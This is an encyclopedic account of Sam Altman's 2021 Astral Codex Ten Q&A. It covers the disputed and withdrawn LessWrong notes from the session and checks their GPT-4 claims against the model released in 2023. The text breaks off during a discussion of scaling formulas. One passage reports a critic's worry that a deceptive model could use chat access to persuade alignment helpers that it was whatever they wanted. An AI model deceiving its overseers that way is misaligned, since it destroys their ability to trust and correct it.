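# Sam Altman's September 2021 Q&amp;A at the Astral Codex Ten online meetup: what was reported about GPT-4 and AGI, and how it turned out

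## The meetup and what the notes reported

On 5 September 2021 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, answered questions at an online meetup for readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody recorded the session. An attendee who writes as p.b. took notes and posted them on the discussion site LessWrong, where other attendees disputed them. The post was later removed at Altman's request. The notes covered GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which p.b. meant a program able to do most economically useful tasks.

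Astral Codex Ten is a blog about medicine, science, politics and AI by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist. He started it in January 2021 as the successor to Slate Star Codex, and its readers hold meetups in many cities and online. LessWrong is an older forum with much the same readership. Its members write about human reasoning and, increasingly, about the alignment problem, which is how to design a possible AGI so that it is safe. About 250 people came to the September meetup, most of them from LessWrong, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, a 2021 press report that is now the fullest public account of p.b.'s notes.

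Altman was already prominent in Silicon Valley. He had been president of Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator, from 2014 to 2019, and had co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015, according to the biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). He also spoke in public fairly often, though the meetup was more private than an event such as Scale AI's June 2021 conference. The company later put his conversation there online as *The Future of AI Research with Sam Altman of Open AI* (2021).

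### A Q&A without a recording

Joshua Fox (2021) announced the event on LessWrong on 25 August in *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen Online Meetup*. The meetup began at 10:30 a.m. Pacific time with a Q&A and continued in video-chat rooms for socialising. People could ask about AI, AGI, OpenAI or anything else. Anyone could register, but there was room for only 250 people.

This was Altman's second visit. The first, almost a year earlier, had what Fox called record attendance. The invitation to it had proposed a similar list of subjects, including "GPT-N", meaning whatever models would follow GPT-3. p.b. later described how painful it had been to learn that there was no recording of that first conversation and no other way to find out what Altman had said. So p.b. took notes at the second session and posted them for people who were in the wrong time zone, had missed the announcement, or had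 not got a place.

The notes listed about thirty short points, condensing answers that often ran for several minutes and leaving out the questions. p.b. warned readers that the notes were not verbatim and that writing down one part of an answer had often meant missing the next, and invited corrections.

### GPT-3 and the terms of the claims

OpenAI's best-known product at the time was GPT-3, a 2020 language model that generates, translates and summarises text. The company sold access to it through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. In early 2021 OpenAI showed DALL-E, which makes images from written captions. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on program code, followed that summer. It powered GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as programmers type. (OpenAI later gave the name Codex to a different product, a coding agent.) The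 first outside testers had been using Codex for only a few weeks at the time of the meetup.

Most of the claims about GPT-4 compare it with GPT-3 on a few technical measures. The first is size, which is counted in parameters. A language model is in effect a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in it that training adjusts a little at a time until the model predicts text well. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2.

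A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and produces its output one token at a time. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, according to *GPT-4 Predictions*, a LessWrong forecast from early 2023.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation is six times the parameters times the training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. For GPT-3 this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly 3.15 × 10²³ operations, and *GPT-4 Predictions* gives 3.14 × 10²³. A company can therefore use far more compute on a model by training it on more text, without making it bigger.

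A context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-3's held 2,048, or around 1,500 English words, and Codex's held 4,096. Long windows require a lot of computation because the standard design compares every token with every other, so doubling the window roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data. DALL-E is multimodal because it connects text with images, while GPT-3 works only with text.

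### The reported claims

The full notes are no longer public, so their claims are known only through other sources. The Decoder paraphrased p.b.'s post at the time, and a few attendees mentioned particular answers in LessWrong comments. Later quotations appear mainly in *GPT-4 Predictions* and in *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It*, an article published on Towards Data Science about seven months after the meetup. Agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because The Decoder's report rests entirely on the notes, and even the attendee who most clearly backed up the GPT-4 claims from memory had also read notes of the session.

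| Subject | Reported claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | It will be a text-only model | The Decoder; later quotations |
| GPT-4 | It will not be much bigger than GPT-3 | The Decoder; an attendee's comment |
| GPT-4 | It will use far more compute than GPT-3 | The Decoder; an attendee's comment |
| GPT-4 | It will have a longer context window | The Decoder; an attendee's comment |
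| GPT-4 | It may use a different loss function | Later quotation: one reader's comment under *GPT-4 Predictions* |
| GPT-4 | It will not have 100 trillion parameters | The Decoder; later quotation |
| Products | Available compute goes to Codex first | The Decoder |
| Products | Codex will change how programmers work in less than a year | The Decoder |
| Products | OpenAI will release DALL-E, date not given | The Decoder |
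| Products | The paid API is profitable but cannot fund the next generation of AI | The Decoder |
| AGI | There is a 50% chance that AI takes over numerous human tasks by 2035 | The Decoder |
| AGI | AGI will probably arrive gradually | The Decoder |
| AGI | Self-improving AI is the sign to watch for | The Decoder |
| AGI | The hardware for AGI probably exists already, given enough investment | The Decoder |

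Altman's reported comment about 100 trillion parameters was a response to a rumour. In August 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, had told WIRED that GPT-4 would be about that size and was several years away, citing a conversation with OpenAI. That would be more than 500 times as many parameters as GPT-3 had. According to The Decoder, Altman said that a model on that scale was a long way off and that OpenAI was not aiming for it with GPT-4. *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It* withdrew the same figure, which its writer had suggested in an earlier article, because of the Q&A.

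The surprising part was that GPT-4 would use far more compute without being much bigger. In 2020 OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its training compute. *GPT-4 Predictions* summarises their advice as spending most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times bigger and trained on about twice as much text. On that advice, GPT-4 should have been much larger. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, concluded instead that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, beat their own earlier model of 280 billion after training on more than four times as much text. *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It* offers this as a possible explanation of Altman's remark. DeepMind's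 result came out about half a year after the meetup, which weakens this explanation, though OpenAI may have known something similar from its own experiments.

The Decoder reported that Altman expected most of the progress to come from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for particular uses. One commenter on LessWrong believed he had implied that OpenAI was simply training a GPT-3-like model for much longer. When an attendee asked for a source, the commenter could no longer tell whether this was a memory or an inference. The attendee thought more was going on, and remembered Altman talking in general terms about future models that would think for longer about harder questions. That would use compute for answering rather than training. The surviving wording about GPT-4 doesn't make clear which kind he had in mind, though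 later readers took it to mean training.

The claim about a changed loss function has the weakest support of any in the table. It depends on a single reader, who raised it in early 2023 and didn't know what effect the change would have. A loss function is the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. For GPT-3, it was roughly how little probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. Changing it would change what the model learns to do, which is a bigger step than adding data.

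Altman said OpenAI would put its available computing power into Codex, which was already improving with feedback from testers, before turning to GPT-4. DALL-E would also be released, on terms he did not disclose. He conceded that it could not yet match text-only models at language, but he expected multimodal models to overtake them within a few years. If they didn't, he said, it would call into question a bet OpenAI had made. He also hoped for specialised multimodal models in fields such as law, biology and therapy, though he thought very few companies would have the computing power to build them.

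The remark about the API is the only one about money. The Decoder gave no figures, and "profitable" may mean only that customers paid more than it cost to run the models. Codex had only just opened to testers, so most of any profit must have come from GPT-3. It is easy to believe the claim that these profits could not pay for the next generation. *GPT-4 Predictions* cites an estimate of about $2 million for one training run of GPT-3 on newer chips, and guesses that GPT-4 would need about 18 times the compute. At the same prices, one successful run would cost about $36 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

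The Decoder reported that Altman gave a 50 per cent chance of AI taking over numerous tasks from humans by 2035, and that he added this would not yet amount to AGI. "Numerous tasks" is a lower bar than p.b.'s definition, "most economically useful tasks", so the meaning of the date depends on which wording one follows. Altman's expectation of a gradual arrival was also conditional. He regarded AI systems that improve themselves as the critical point, when people would have to be very attentive. If that ability came unexpectedly early, he would change his mind, and explosive progress would then be possible.

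Altman did not expect a shortage of computing power to hold AGI back. He thought it still required larger models and scientific breakthroughs in algorithms. The need for larger models is in slight tension with his reported suggestion that people would be surprised how much better AI could become without more parameters. Both could be true if he was describing the next few years in the suggestion about parameters and everything needed to reach AGI in the other remark, but this distinction does not appear in the paraphrase.

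The surviving notes contain little about safety. One reader, worried by this, found only two relevant points: that imitating human behaviour was probably a much safer way to build AI than evolving a population of agents, and that people helping with alignment might get chat access. An attendee recalled that Altman had also called safety one of his top few concerns and had said that OpenAI's work on it still needed to catch up with its work on capabilities.

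## How the notes were disputed, withdrawn and spread

LessWrong readers at first welcomed p.b.'s post. Within about a day, attendees were arguing over whether it represented Altman fairly, and p.b. revised several points in response. Considerably later, people began arguing over whether anyone should have published notes at all, and that argument led to the removal.

### The dispute over accuracy

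The sharpest complaint came from an attendee who thought the notes badly misrepresented Altman and got some things flatly wrong. As an example, the attendee cited p.b.'s statement that GPT-5, which did not yet exist, might be able to pass the Turing test, but that this was probably not worth the effort. (In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.) The attendee remembered Altman being asked how far away this was and answering that the technology would allow it fairly soon, but that the work involved would be considerable and OpenAI had better uses for its time, so the company was unlikely to try. On this account, Altman was talking about priorities, and p.b. had turned his answer into a forecast about a particular model. The attendee added that the word "might" made the forecast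 almost meaningless.

p.b. replied that Altman had named GPT-5 himself, and that "probably not worth the effort" already told readers that the job was big and OpenAI would not do it. p.b. also complained of having to satisfy a critic who wanted more hedging in general and less of it in this sentence.

A third participant compared p.b. and the critic to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. In this participant's reconstruction, Altman said that OpenAI did not want to aim for the Turing test because passing it was useless and the company could only do a few things at a time. He also said that OpenAI could pass it with a few years of work, and that a hypothetical GPT-5 could probably do so alone. These statements are compatible, and p.b. and the critic had each kept the parts that interested them. The participant took "GPT-5" to mean only another increase of roughly a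 hundredfold, since Altman had not defined it.

If the reconstruction is right, p.b.'s line was accurate but left out the question Altman was answering. The critic made the general point that when someone asks whether a thing is possible and the speaker agrees, a note that reads "x is possible" makes it sound as if the speaker volunteered the idea. p.b. answered that the post had "Q&A" at the very top. Readers could tell from this that there had been questions, but not what Altman had been responding to.

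Attendees also disputed p.b.'s note that self-improving AI would be a warning sign for AGI. One remembered Altman saying that he expected smooth progress, and naming self-improvement with sudden jumps in ability only when someone asked what would change his mind. Others remembered him talking about a change in the slope of a graph of AI abilities, which a large drop in the computing power needed could also cause. One of them never found out what the graph's vertical axis measured, because there was no time to ask. p.b. said Altman had mentioned self-improvement twice, so the critics may have missed the first mention.

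p.b. did concede that Altman had hedged all his claims about the further future more than the notes showed. That covers the AGI date, which one attendee remembered as a forecast for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on a very large scale.

p.b. gave the most ground on merging, the idea that people might join with AI, for instance through a brain-computer interface that connects the nervous system to a machine. The original line presented merging through such an interface as the most likely path to a good outcome. An attendee remembered something weaker: if things go well, some degree of merging will probably have happened, and an interface may be the likeliest way to do it. p.b. admitted to having shortened the answer too much and offered a version with "maybe" before the interface. The attendee still objected, because the new version kept the suggestion that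 merging would bring the good outcome about. Pizza will likely be part of a good future too, the attendee wrote. p.b. then agreed with the weaker reading.

The disagreement was about whether the claim concerned the probability of merging with AI given a good future, or the probability of a good future given merging. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 possible futures are good, and that people merge with AI in 18 of the good ones and 72 of the 80 bad ones. Merging then happens in 90 per cent of good futures. But only 18 of the 90 futures with merging are good, and 2 of the 10 without it, which is 20 per cent in both cases. Merging therefore doesn't make a good future more likely in this example.

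The stronger reading would be consistent with Altman's earlier writing. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he called a merge "probably our best-case scenario", because he worried about two species both wanting to be dominant when only one can be. He used the word loosely, to include both electrodes in the brain and becoming close friends with a chatbot. The essay doesn't show what he said in 2021, but it makes p.b.'s first version easier to understand.

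The complaint about safety was partly about Altman himself. reverendfoom, the LessWrong user who had found only two relevant points in the notes, objected to both. The first came with a remark that people could tell GPT to be empathic. reverendfoom objected that this assumes the model already does what people tell it, which is much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. The second point was chat access, which a deceptive model could use to convince the people helping with alignment that it was whatever they wanted it to be. reverendfoom also cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had argued that imitating humans does not help to control a system like AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Nobody knows how to combine human imitation with such a system so that the result produces only proteins that people would want.

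An attendee replied that the remark about empathy had answered a question, something like "How can we make AI empathic?", and that the full answer was much longer and less dismissive. GPT-3 did already act more empathically when a user told it to. Reverendfoom's objection applies equally to the full answer, even if Altman's tone was better than the notes suggested. The attendee also remembered Altman saying that OpenAI had done promising alignment work over the past year and that it would be good for more people to go into safety, though not many specifics. So the notes probably understated how much he said about safety, but there may not have been much detail to record. The attendee warned readers against judging Altman's priorities from the notes, since the audience had chosen the subjects and p.b. had chosen which answers to write down.

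Other attendees added points that p.b. had missed. One recalled Altman comparing parameter counts to processors' gigahertz ratings, which people used to compare but no longer care about. Altman expected training compute to replace parameter count as the measure of a model. This attendee also remembered that OpenAI's most pessimistic estimate of the electricity needed to run an AGI was about the output of one nuclear power plant. An OpenAI researcher had suggested testing a model for consciousness by training it on text that never mentions the idea, then explaining the idea and seeing whether the model responds with recognition. The Decoder's report included none of these points.

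### The dispute over confidentiality

Everyone agreed that the talk was not to be recorded, but attendees disagreed about whether this condition also covered notes. One of them first wrote that the introduction to the talk had explicitly put it "off the record". The same attendee later could not recall the phrasing, but had a distinct impression that Altman wanted no recording and no transcript. Nobody else in the discussion remembered the words "off the record". p.b. thought that any such request had gone to the organisers and not to the participants, and pointed out that the invitation did not mention recordings, transcripts or notes. Another commenter wrote that Altman had apparently said people could share notes with friends. If so, he did not object to private sharing, but it is unclear whether he would have accepted a public post.

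Alberto Romero later gave firmer accounts. In *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It*, he wrote that Altman had asked participants to be discreet. In *GPT-4*, an essay from around the turn of 2023 for his newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge, he wrote that Altman had explicitly asked them not to reveal anything from the talk. Both pieces came out long after LessWrong users had learned what Altman preferred, so they are weak evidence of what he said on the day.

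p.b.'s critics argued that the exact words did not matter much. Altman's was the only talk in the series with a ban on recording, they said, and a considerate person would have checked with him or with Joshua Fox, the organiser, before posting. One reply was that rough notes are different from a transcript and would be much less useful to a journalist looking for quotations. That turned out to be too optimistic, since The Decoder built a whole article on them. p.b. had understood the ban as a way for Altman to speak more freely and stay out of the mainstream press. p.b. had also left out of the notes that one of his answers began with a remark about the question being dangerous.

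Some critics called the post a "defection", a term from the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If the same players expect to meet again, cooperation can be the better choice, because each can punish a betrayal next time. This was Altman's second session, and readers wanted a third. The critics argued that if he had expected someone to publish his answers, he would have said less or stayed away, and people outside OpenAI would have learned less about its plans.

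reverendfoom turned the accusation around. Altman led an organisation with "a real chance of bringing about the literal end of the world", and keeping his views secret was therefore a defection against everyone else. The only exception was information that would help less careful competitors. If a head of state had discussed plans for nuclear weapons at such a meeting, reverendfoom argued, nobody would suggest taking the notes down. An opponent answered that a head of state who expected publicity would not have come. reverendfoom accepted this and went further, concluding that it was worth more for a small number of people in the alignment community to keep getting better information, and to act on it, than for one post to stay public. That is only true if those people can act on what they hear, which is hard to check from outside.

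Another user objected to the removal as censorship. This user thought a forum should delete spam, but shouldn't delete anything else to make Altman more comfortable, and that any such decision belonged to the author. Someone compared the case to a newspaper and a reporter agreeing to drop a story because of a problem with a source. The user didn't think newspapers were a good model, and worried about moderators doing favours for rich and powerful people. The comparison does fit in one respect, since p.b. supported the removal, as the reporter did in the comparison.

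One commenter also argued that a rule of always asking permission would keep useful information from spreading, because asking takes effort and Altman is hard to reach. Another replied that trust between AI developers and safety researchers mattered enough to favour discretion in doubtful cases, but by the end of the exchange no longer thought p.b. had done something obviously wrong.

### The removal

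A commenter had already asked p.b. to take the notes down, but p.b. had wanted to keep them up. Meanwhile, links from other sites were bringing in many readers. The moderators considered showing the post only to registered users, or to users with enough karma (points earned from other members' votes), but LessWrong had no such feature and they did not want to wait until they had built one.

The moderators asked someone close to Altman what he would want, and this person was highly confident that he would prefer the post to come down. They took it down until they could hear from Altman, and p.b. publicly backed the decision. The moderator with the final say said that without the answer from the person close to Altman, they would very likely have left the post up, because an unclear request for confidentiality was not enough to act on.

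The same moderator then said that p.b. was free to leave the notes down in any case. If Altman asked for the notes to stay down and had compelling reasons, the moderators would probably agree. If his reasons were not compelling, for example because he wanted to deceive people, they would encourage p.b. to republish. If he gave no clear answer, p.b. would decide.

Altman replied that he liked to be able to talk with this community in an "off the record-ish way", and the notes stayed down. p.b. took the "-ish" as a sign that Altman had no exact level of secrecy in mind either. Another commenter thought Altman was expressing a preference, not complaining that p.b. had broken an agreement.

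The moderators took the summary down before Altman answered, acting on another person's prediction of what he would say. The Decoder wrote that it had come down at Altman's request, which is a fair description of why it stayed down. One moderator described a significant controversy among them and still believed that the post should have stayed up. The commenter who had first asked p.b. to remove the notes apologised for using the word "defection" and took some of the blame, writing that "we clearly should have been more explicit".

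p.b. offered to contribute to a private document for people who had missed the session. That left the question of what everyone else could say in public. One commenter proposed that people should not publish lists of Altman's statements, give interviews about them, or title a post "Sam Altman thinks X" if the meetup was their only evidence. Otherwise they should be free to discuss what they had learned, because nobody can remember indefinitely which of the facts in their head are secret. Another commenter agreed that the topics were fine and the appeals to Altman's authority were not. This was considerate towards Altman, but it also encouraged people to repeat the claims without saying where they came from.

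### The retellings

The Decoder was the most careful of the outlets that reported on the notes. It told readers that its material came from a user's summary, that no recording existed, and that the statements should not be taken as an official announcement. It did not mention that attendees had disputed the summary, or that p.b. had warned of gaps and errors. After the opening caveats, it reported most of the claims with "Altman said", and in one place "Altman also confirms".

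Another news article from 2021 dropped the caveats and described the Q&A as an interview. It said GPT-4 would not be "any bigger" than GPT-3, whereas attendees remembered "not much bigger". It also said GPT-4 would focus more on coding, a priority The Decoder had reported for Codex, not GPT-4. The article presented the line about GPT-5 and the Turing test as a sneak peek at a future model and said this fitted OpenAI's pursuit of AGI. But everyone who had argued over that line on LessWrong agreed that OpenAI did not intend to pursue the test.

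In late 2021 an attendee challenged a LessWrong commenter's claim that GPT-4 was simply GPT-3 with longer training. The commenter argued that OpenAI had not taken GPT-3 through even one full pass of its training text, that longer training often improves a model of fixed size more than most changes to its design, and that much larger models are harder to run for customers. The attendee replied that, under the scaling laws of the time, developers should stop well before convergence, the point at which further training no longer helps, and that OpenAI had no obvious reason to ignore them. But the attendee called the claim a reasonable guess and mainly wanted the commenter to label it as a deduction. The commenter edited the post to sound less certain.

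Romero took the rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters from WIRED and made it the headline of an article in September 2021. He later remembered Altman denying it "soon after I published". A blog's reprint, *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters* (2022), dates the article to 11 September, six days after the meetup, so either an earlier version had appeared elsewhere or Romero had the order wrong. By his own account, he waited until April 2022 to correct the figure out of respect for Altman's request, although The Decoder had already reported the denial.

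Meanwhile, the false number spread widely. Romero's first article reached about 100,000 views, and the reprint appeared more than six months after he had published the correction. The Algorithmic Bridge describes two images on Twitter comparing the sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-4 that together had about five million views. Romero apologised for his part in spreading the number and blamed, among other things, his own headline, which had presented one executive's "about 100 trillion" as settled fact.

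His correction had some of the same weakness. He promised "official info" in the subtitle of *GPT-4 Is Coming Soon. Here's What We Know About It*, although The Decoder had told its readers that the information was not official. The article named Altman and a Q&A but not p.b.'s notes or the dispute over them. Romero may have relied partly on his own memory, since he wrote that he had kept silent until then. He also went beyond the remarks by concluding that GPT-4 would be a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, because it would not be much larger than GPT-3. He guessed that it would have between 175 and 280 billion parameters.

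*GPT-4 Predictions* introduced the claims in early 2023 with "He said", and the technology site Next Big Future copied paragraphs from it. But one reader objected that Altman's remark about a text-only model was very old by then, and that OpenAI would have trained the current GPT-4 well after he made the remark.

In *GPT-4 Specs*, a LessWrong discussion from 2023, the claim about size had become that GPT-4 had fewer parameters than GPT-3. A commenter estimated that about 343 billion parameters would fit on one of the machines OpenAI was thought to use, assuming eight processors of 80 gigabytes each and two bytes per parameter. For a lower limit, the commenter used online references to an interview in which Altman had supposedly made the claim, although it would have made GPT-3's 175 billion parameters an upper limit. Someone in the same discussion traced the remark to a Chinese news site,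 which gave the Astral Codex Ten meetup as its source, but could not find a transcript or video to check the quotation.

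## The GPT-4 claims against the model released in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eighteen months after the meetup. The accompanying *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a model that takes text and images as input and produces text. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token in a document, then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training. The model finished training in August 2022. It scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam and got 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

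OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, training compute, hardware or the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. The most surprising claims in the notes were about size and compute, so the grades for those claims depend on outside estimates.

| Reported claim | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 will use far more compute than GPT-3 | Right | Outside estimates |
| GPT-4 will not be much bigger than GPT-3 | Partly right | Leaks |
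| GPT-4 will not have 100 trillion parameters | Right | Leaks |
| GPT-4 will be a text-only model | Wrong | OpenAI's technical report |
| GPT-4 will have a longer context window | Right | OpenAI's specifications |
| GPT-4 may use a different loss function | Undecidable | OpenAI's technical report, which points against it |
| OpenAI will release DALL-E | Right | The release of DALL-E 2 |
| Multimodal models will overtake text-only ones at language | Right | The leading models since 2024 |
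| Very few companies will build specialised multimodal models | Partly right | The number of developers with enough compute |

### Size and compute

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, about 67 times as many as for GPT-3. Epoch AI worked this out from the hardware and the length of the training run, and labels the estimate low-precision. Even if the estimate is five times too high, GPT-4 used about 13 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the claim about compute would still hold.

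Everything public about GPT-4's size comes from leaks and hints. Around the time of the release, the news site Semafor reported one trillion parameters, and its journalist declined to discuss the source, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees 'end of an era' in number of parameters*. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) describes two later claims. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, described eight linked models of 220 billion parameters each, 1.76 trillion in total. In July the research firm SemiAnalysis put the total at about 1.8 trillion, in 16 parts. In 2024 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, mentioned a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters in a keynote. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* noted that many people took this to be GPT-4.

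These reports may not be independent, and people who repeat the same rumour will agree whether or not it is true. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software project, told Hotz that he might have heard the same thing, and guessed that people were sharing such information privately. Nvidia supplied OpenAI's chips and was more likely than most to know the real figure, but it could also have used the leaked one as a convenient example.

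Hotz and SemiAnalysis agreed that GPT-4 is a mixture of experts (MoE). A dense model such as GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, parts of the model have several alternative versions, called experts, and a small gating network selects a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters than a dense model that needs the same amount of computation to run. The parameters used for a given token are called its active parameters.

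Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, the original SemiAnalysis report, argued that OpenAI chose this design because of the cost of running the model, not the cost of training it. A dense model must load every parameter from memory to produce each token. By their calculation, a server with eight of Nvidia's then-newest processors could not run a trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens a second, the speed they thought very fast readers would want; the limit was around 300 billion parameters. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at reading speed on older processors, for six cents per thousand tokens. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4 was a very large dense model, but it does not establish the total number of parameters.

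The leaked details allow a rough estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Each token uses two experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus the parameters shared by all tokens. This comes to about 280 billion active parameters, according to a copy of the leak on LifeArchitect.ai, a site that tracks language models. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text. The approximation used for GPT-3, with active parameters in place of total parameters, gives 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.18 × 10²⁵ operations.

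| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 (estimates) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 175 billion | 1.8 trillion | 10 times |
| Active parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 1.6 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 13 trillion | 43 times |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.18 × 10²⁵ | 69 times |

Nearly all the growth in compute came from data. The result is also very close to Epoch AI's estimate. According to the leak, the training run took 90 to 100 days on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors. Epoch AI uses the same run length, given in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). The two estimates probably share a source, so their agreement mostly means that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other.

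"Not much bigger" describes GPT-4's active parameter count well but is badly wrong about its total. The two counts are the same in a dense model, so people at the meetup had little reason to ask which one Altman meant. Most would have assumed the total, because companies usually described their models that way.

The claim was still useful because, combined with the one about compute, it pointed to longer training. *GPT-4 Predictions* includes a table, averaged from DeepMind's 2022 results, of how much text a dense model of each size should be trained on. For 280 billion parameters, it gives 11 trillion tokens and 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is close to what OpenAI reportedly used.

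### The 100-trillion figure

The rumour that Altman denied began in *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, a WIRED article about a product launch by Andrew Feldman's company, Cerebras. Cerebras said its system could run a model with 120 trillion parameters, when the largest in existence had about one trillion. Feldman was hoping to sell to companies that would want to train a model of that size, so he had a commercial reason to believe that OpenAI was planning one.

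WIRED also asked Altman, who was an investor in Cerebras, whether a version of GPT 100 times larger would necessarily be smarter. He said it was hard to be sure but that he was "optimistic". A model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have 17.5 trillion parameters. Somebody may have confused a hundredfold increase with a total of 100 trillion parameters, though there is no direct evidence of this.

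The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters reappeared in early 2023, in the Twitter images comparing it with GPT-3. Altman called one such chart "complete bullshit" in a January 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, a newsletter about start-ups. His reported denial at the meetup held up too. The highest leaked parameter count for GPT-4 is less than 2% of that figure. Even with no more training text than GPT-3, a dense model with 100 trillion parameters would have needed 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than eight times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

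Altman was also right that such a model was a long way off. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) calculated that existing hardware could probably run one at about $3,000 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. He thought that $3,000 was getting close to the cost of hiring a person to do the same task. In the summer of 2026, Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* reported a rumour that GPT-6 Astra had 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of Feldman's figure.

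### Text, images and DALL-E

The text-only claim is the most clearly wrong, since OpenAI announced GPT-4 as a multimodal model. But at launch OpenAI offered image input to only one partner, Be My Eyes, which makes an app for blind people. It didn't begin opening the feature to paying ChatGPT users until six months later, in late September 2023. *The Dawn of LMMs* (2023), an early study of GPT-4V, the version with vision, still distinguished it from "GPT-4 (no vision)".

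OpenAI may also have added vision late. According to the SemiAnalysis leak, GPT-4 has a vision encoder, which turns images into something the language model can process, and OpenAI trained the combination on about 2 trillion further tokens. If so, the model handled only text after the main training run, as predicted in the notes. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4V describes the pre-training data as both text and images, which suggests otherwise, but the description is brief and could cover two stages of training. Either way, the claim was about GPT-4 as a whole, and the finished model could read images.

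OpenAI never opened the original 2021 DALL-E to the public, but it introduced a much better successor, DALL-E 2, in April 2022 and dropped the waiting list that September. Altman had given no date or terms, so that release is enough to make his claim right.

He had also expected multimodal models to overtake text-only ones at language within a few years. By 2024 the leading general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all accepted images and were among the best at language. OpenAI's bet on multimodal models paid off commercially, but it is less clear that learning from images made the models better at language. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored the same on the bar exam with and without vision, 298 points out of 400.

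Altman hoped for multimodal models specialised in fields such as law and therapy but did not predict them, so this claim is harder to judge. Many companies have adapted general models to these fields instead of training new ones from scratch. He was roughly right to expect that very few companies could afford such work. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models, from about a dozen developers, that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ operations to train.

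### Context window and loss function

OpenAI offered GPT-4 with context windows of 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, four and sixteen times the size of GPT-3's. The larger one holds around 25,000 English words. According to the leak, OpenAI trained the model with the shorter window and produced the longer one by fine-tuning. The claim that GPT-4 would have a longer window was right, but it was a safe one, since GPT-3's window was already twice as long as GPT-2's and Codex had doubled it again. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the model series, lists the limited window among the weaknesses that OpenAI admitted at the release, along with made-up facts and an inability to learn from experience.

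The claim about a different loss function is harder to settle. Someone replying to the reader who had raised it suggested UL2, a method that trains a model on several kinds of prediction, such as filling gaps in a text as well as continuing it. Google researchers had used it to roughly halve the training their PaLM model needed, so a similar change to GPT-4 would have been important. However, OpenAI wrote in the technical report that it had trained GPT-4 to predict the next token, as it had GPT-3, and that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss on that task from much smaller models.

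The claim could still be true of the later training with human feedback, in which the model learns to produce answers that people rate highly rather than to predict text. GPT-3 had no such stage when it came out. Most readers would have taken the remark to mean the main training run, but it is impossible to tell which Altman meant without his words or the question he was answering.

### A forecast that used the notes

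*GPT-4 Predictions*, published about a month before the release, used the claims about text, size and context as inputs to a numerical forecast. The notes gave no figure for compute, so the writer assumed between 2,000 and 15,000 A100 processors running for one to six months. The middle estimate was 5.63 × 10²⁴ operations. For that much compute, DeepMind's results suggested between 175 and 280 billion parameters, and the writer guessed about 200 billion.

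To predict how well the model would perform, the writer used DeepMind's formula for loss:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

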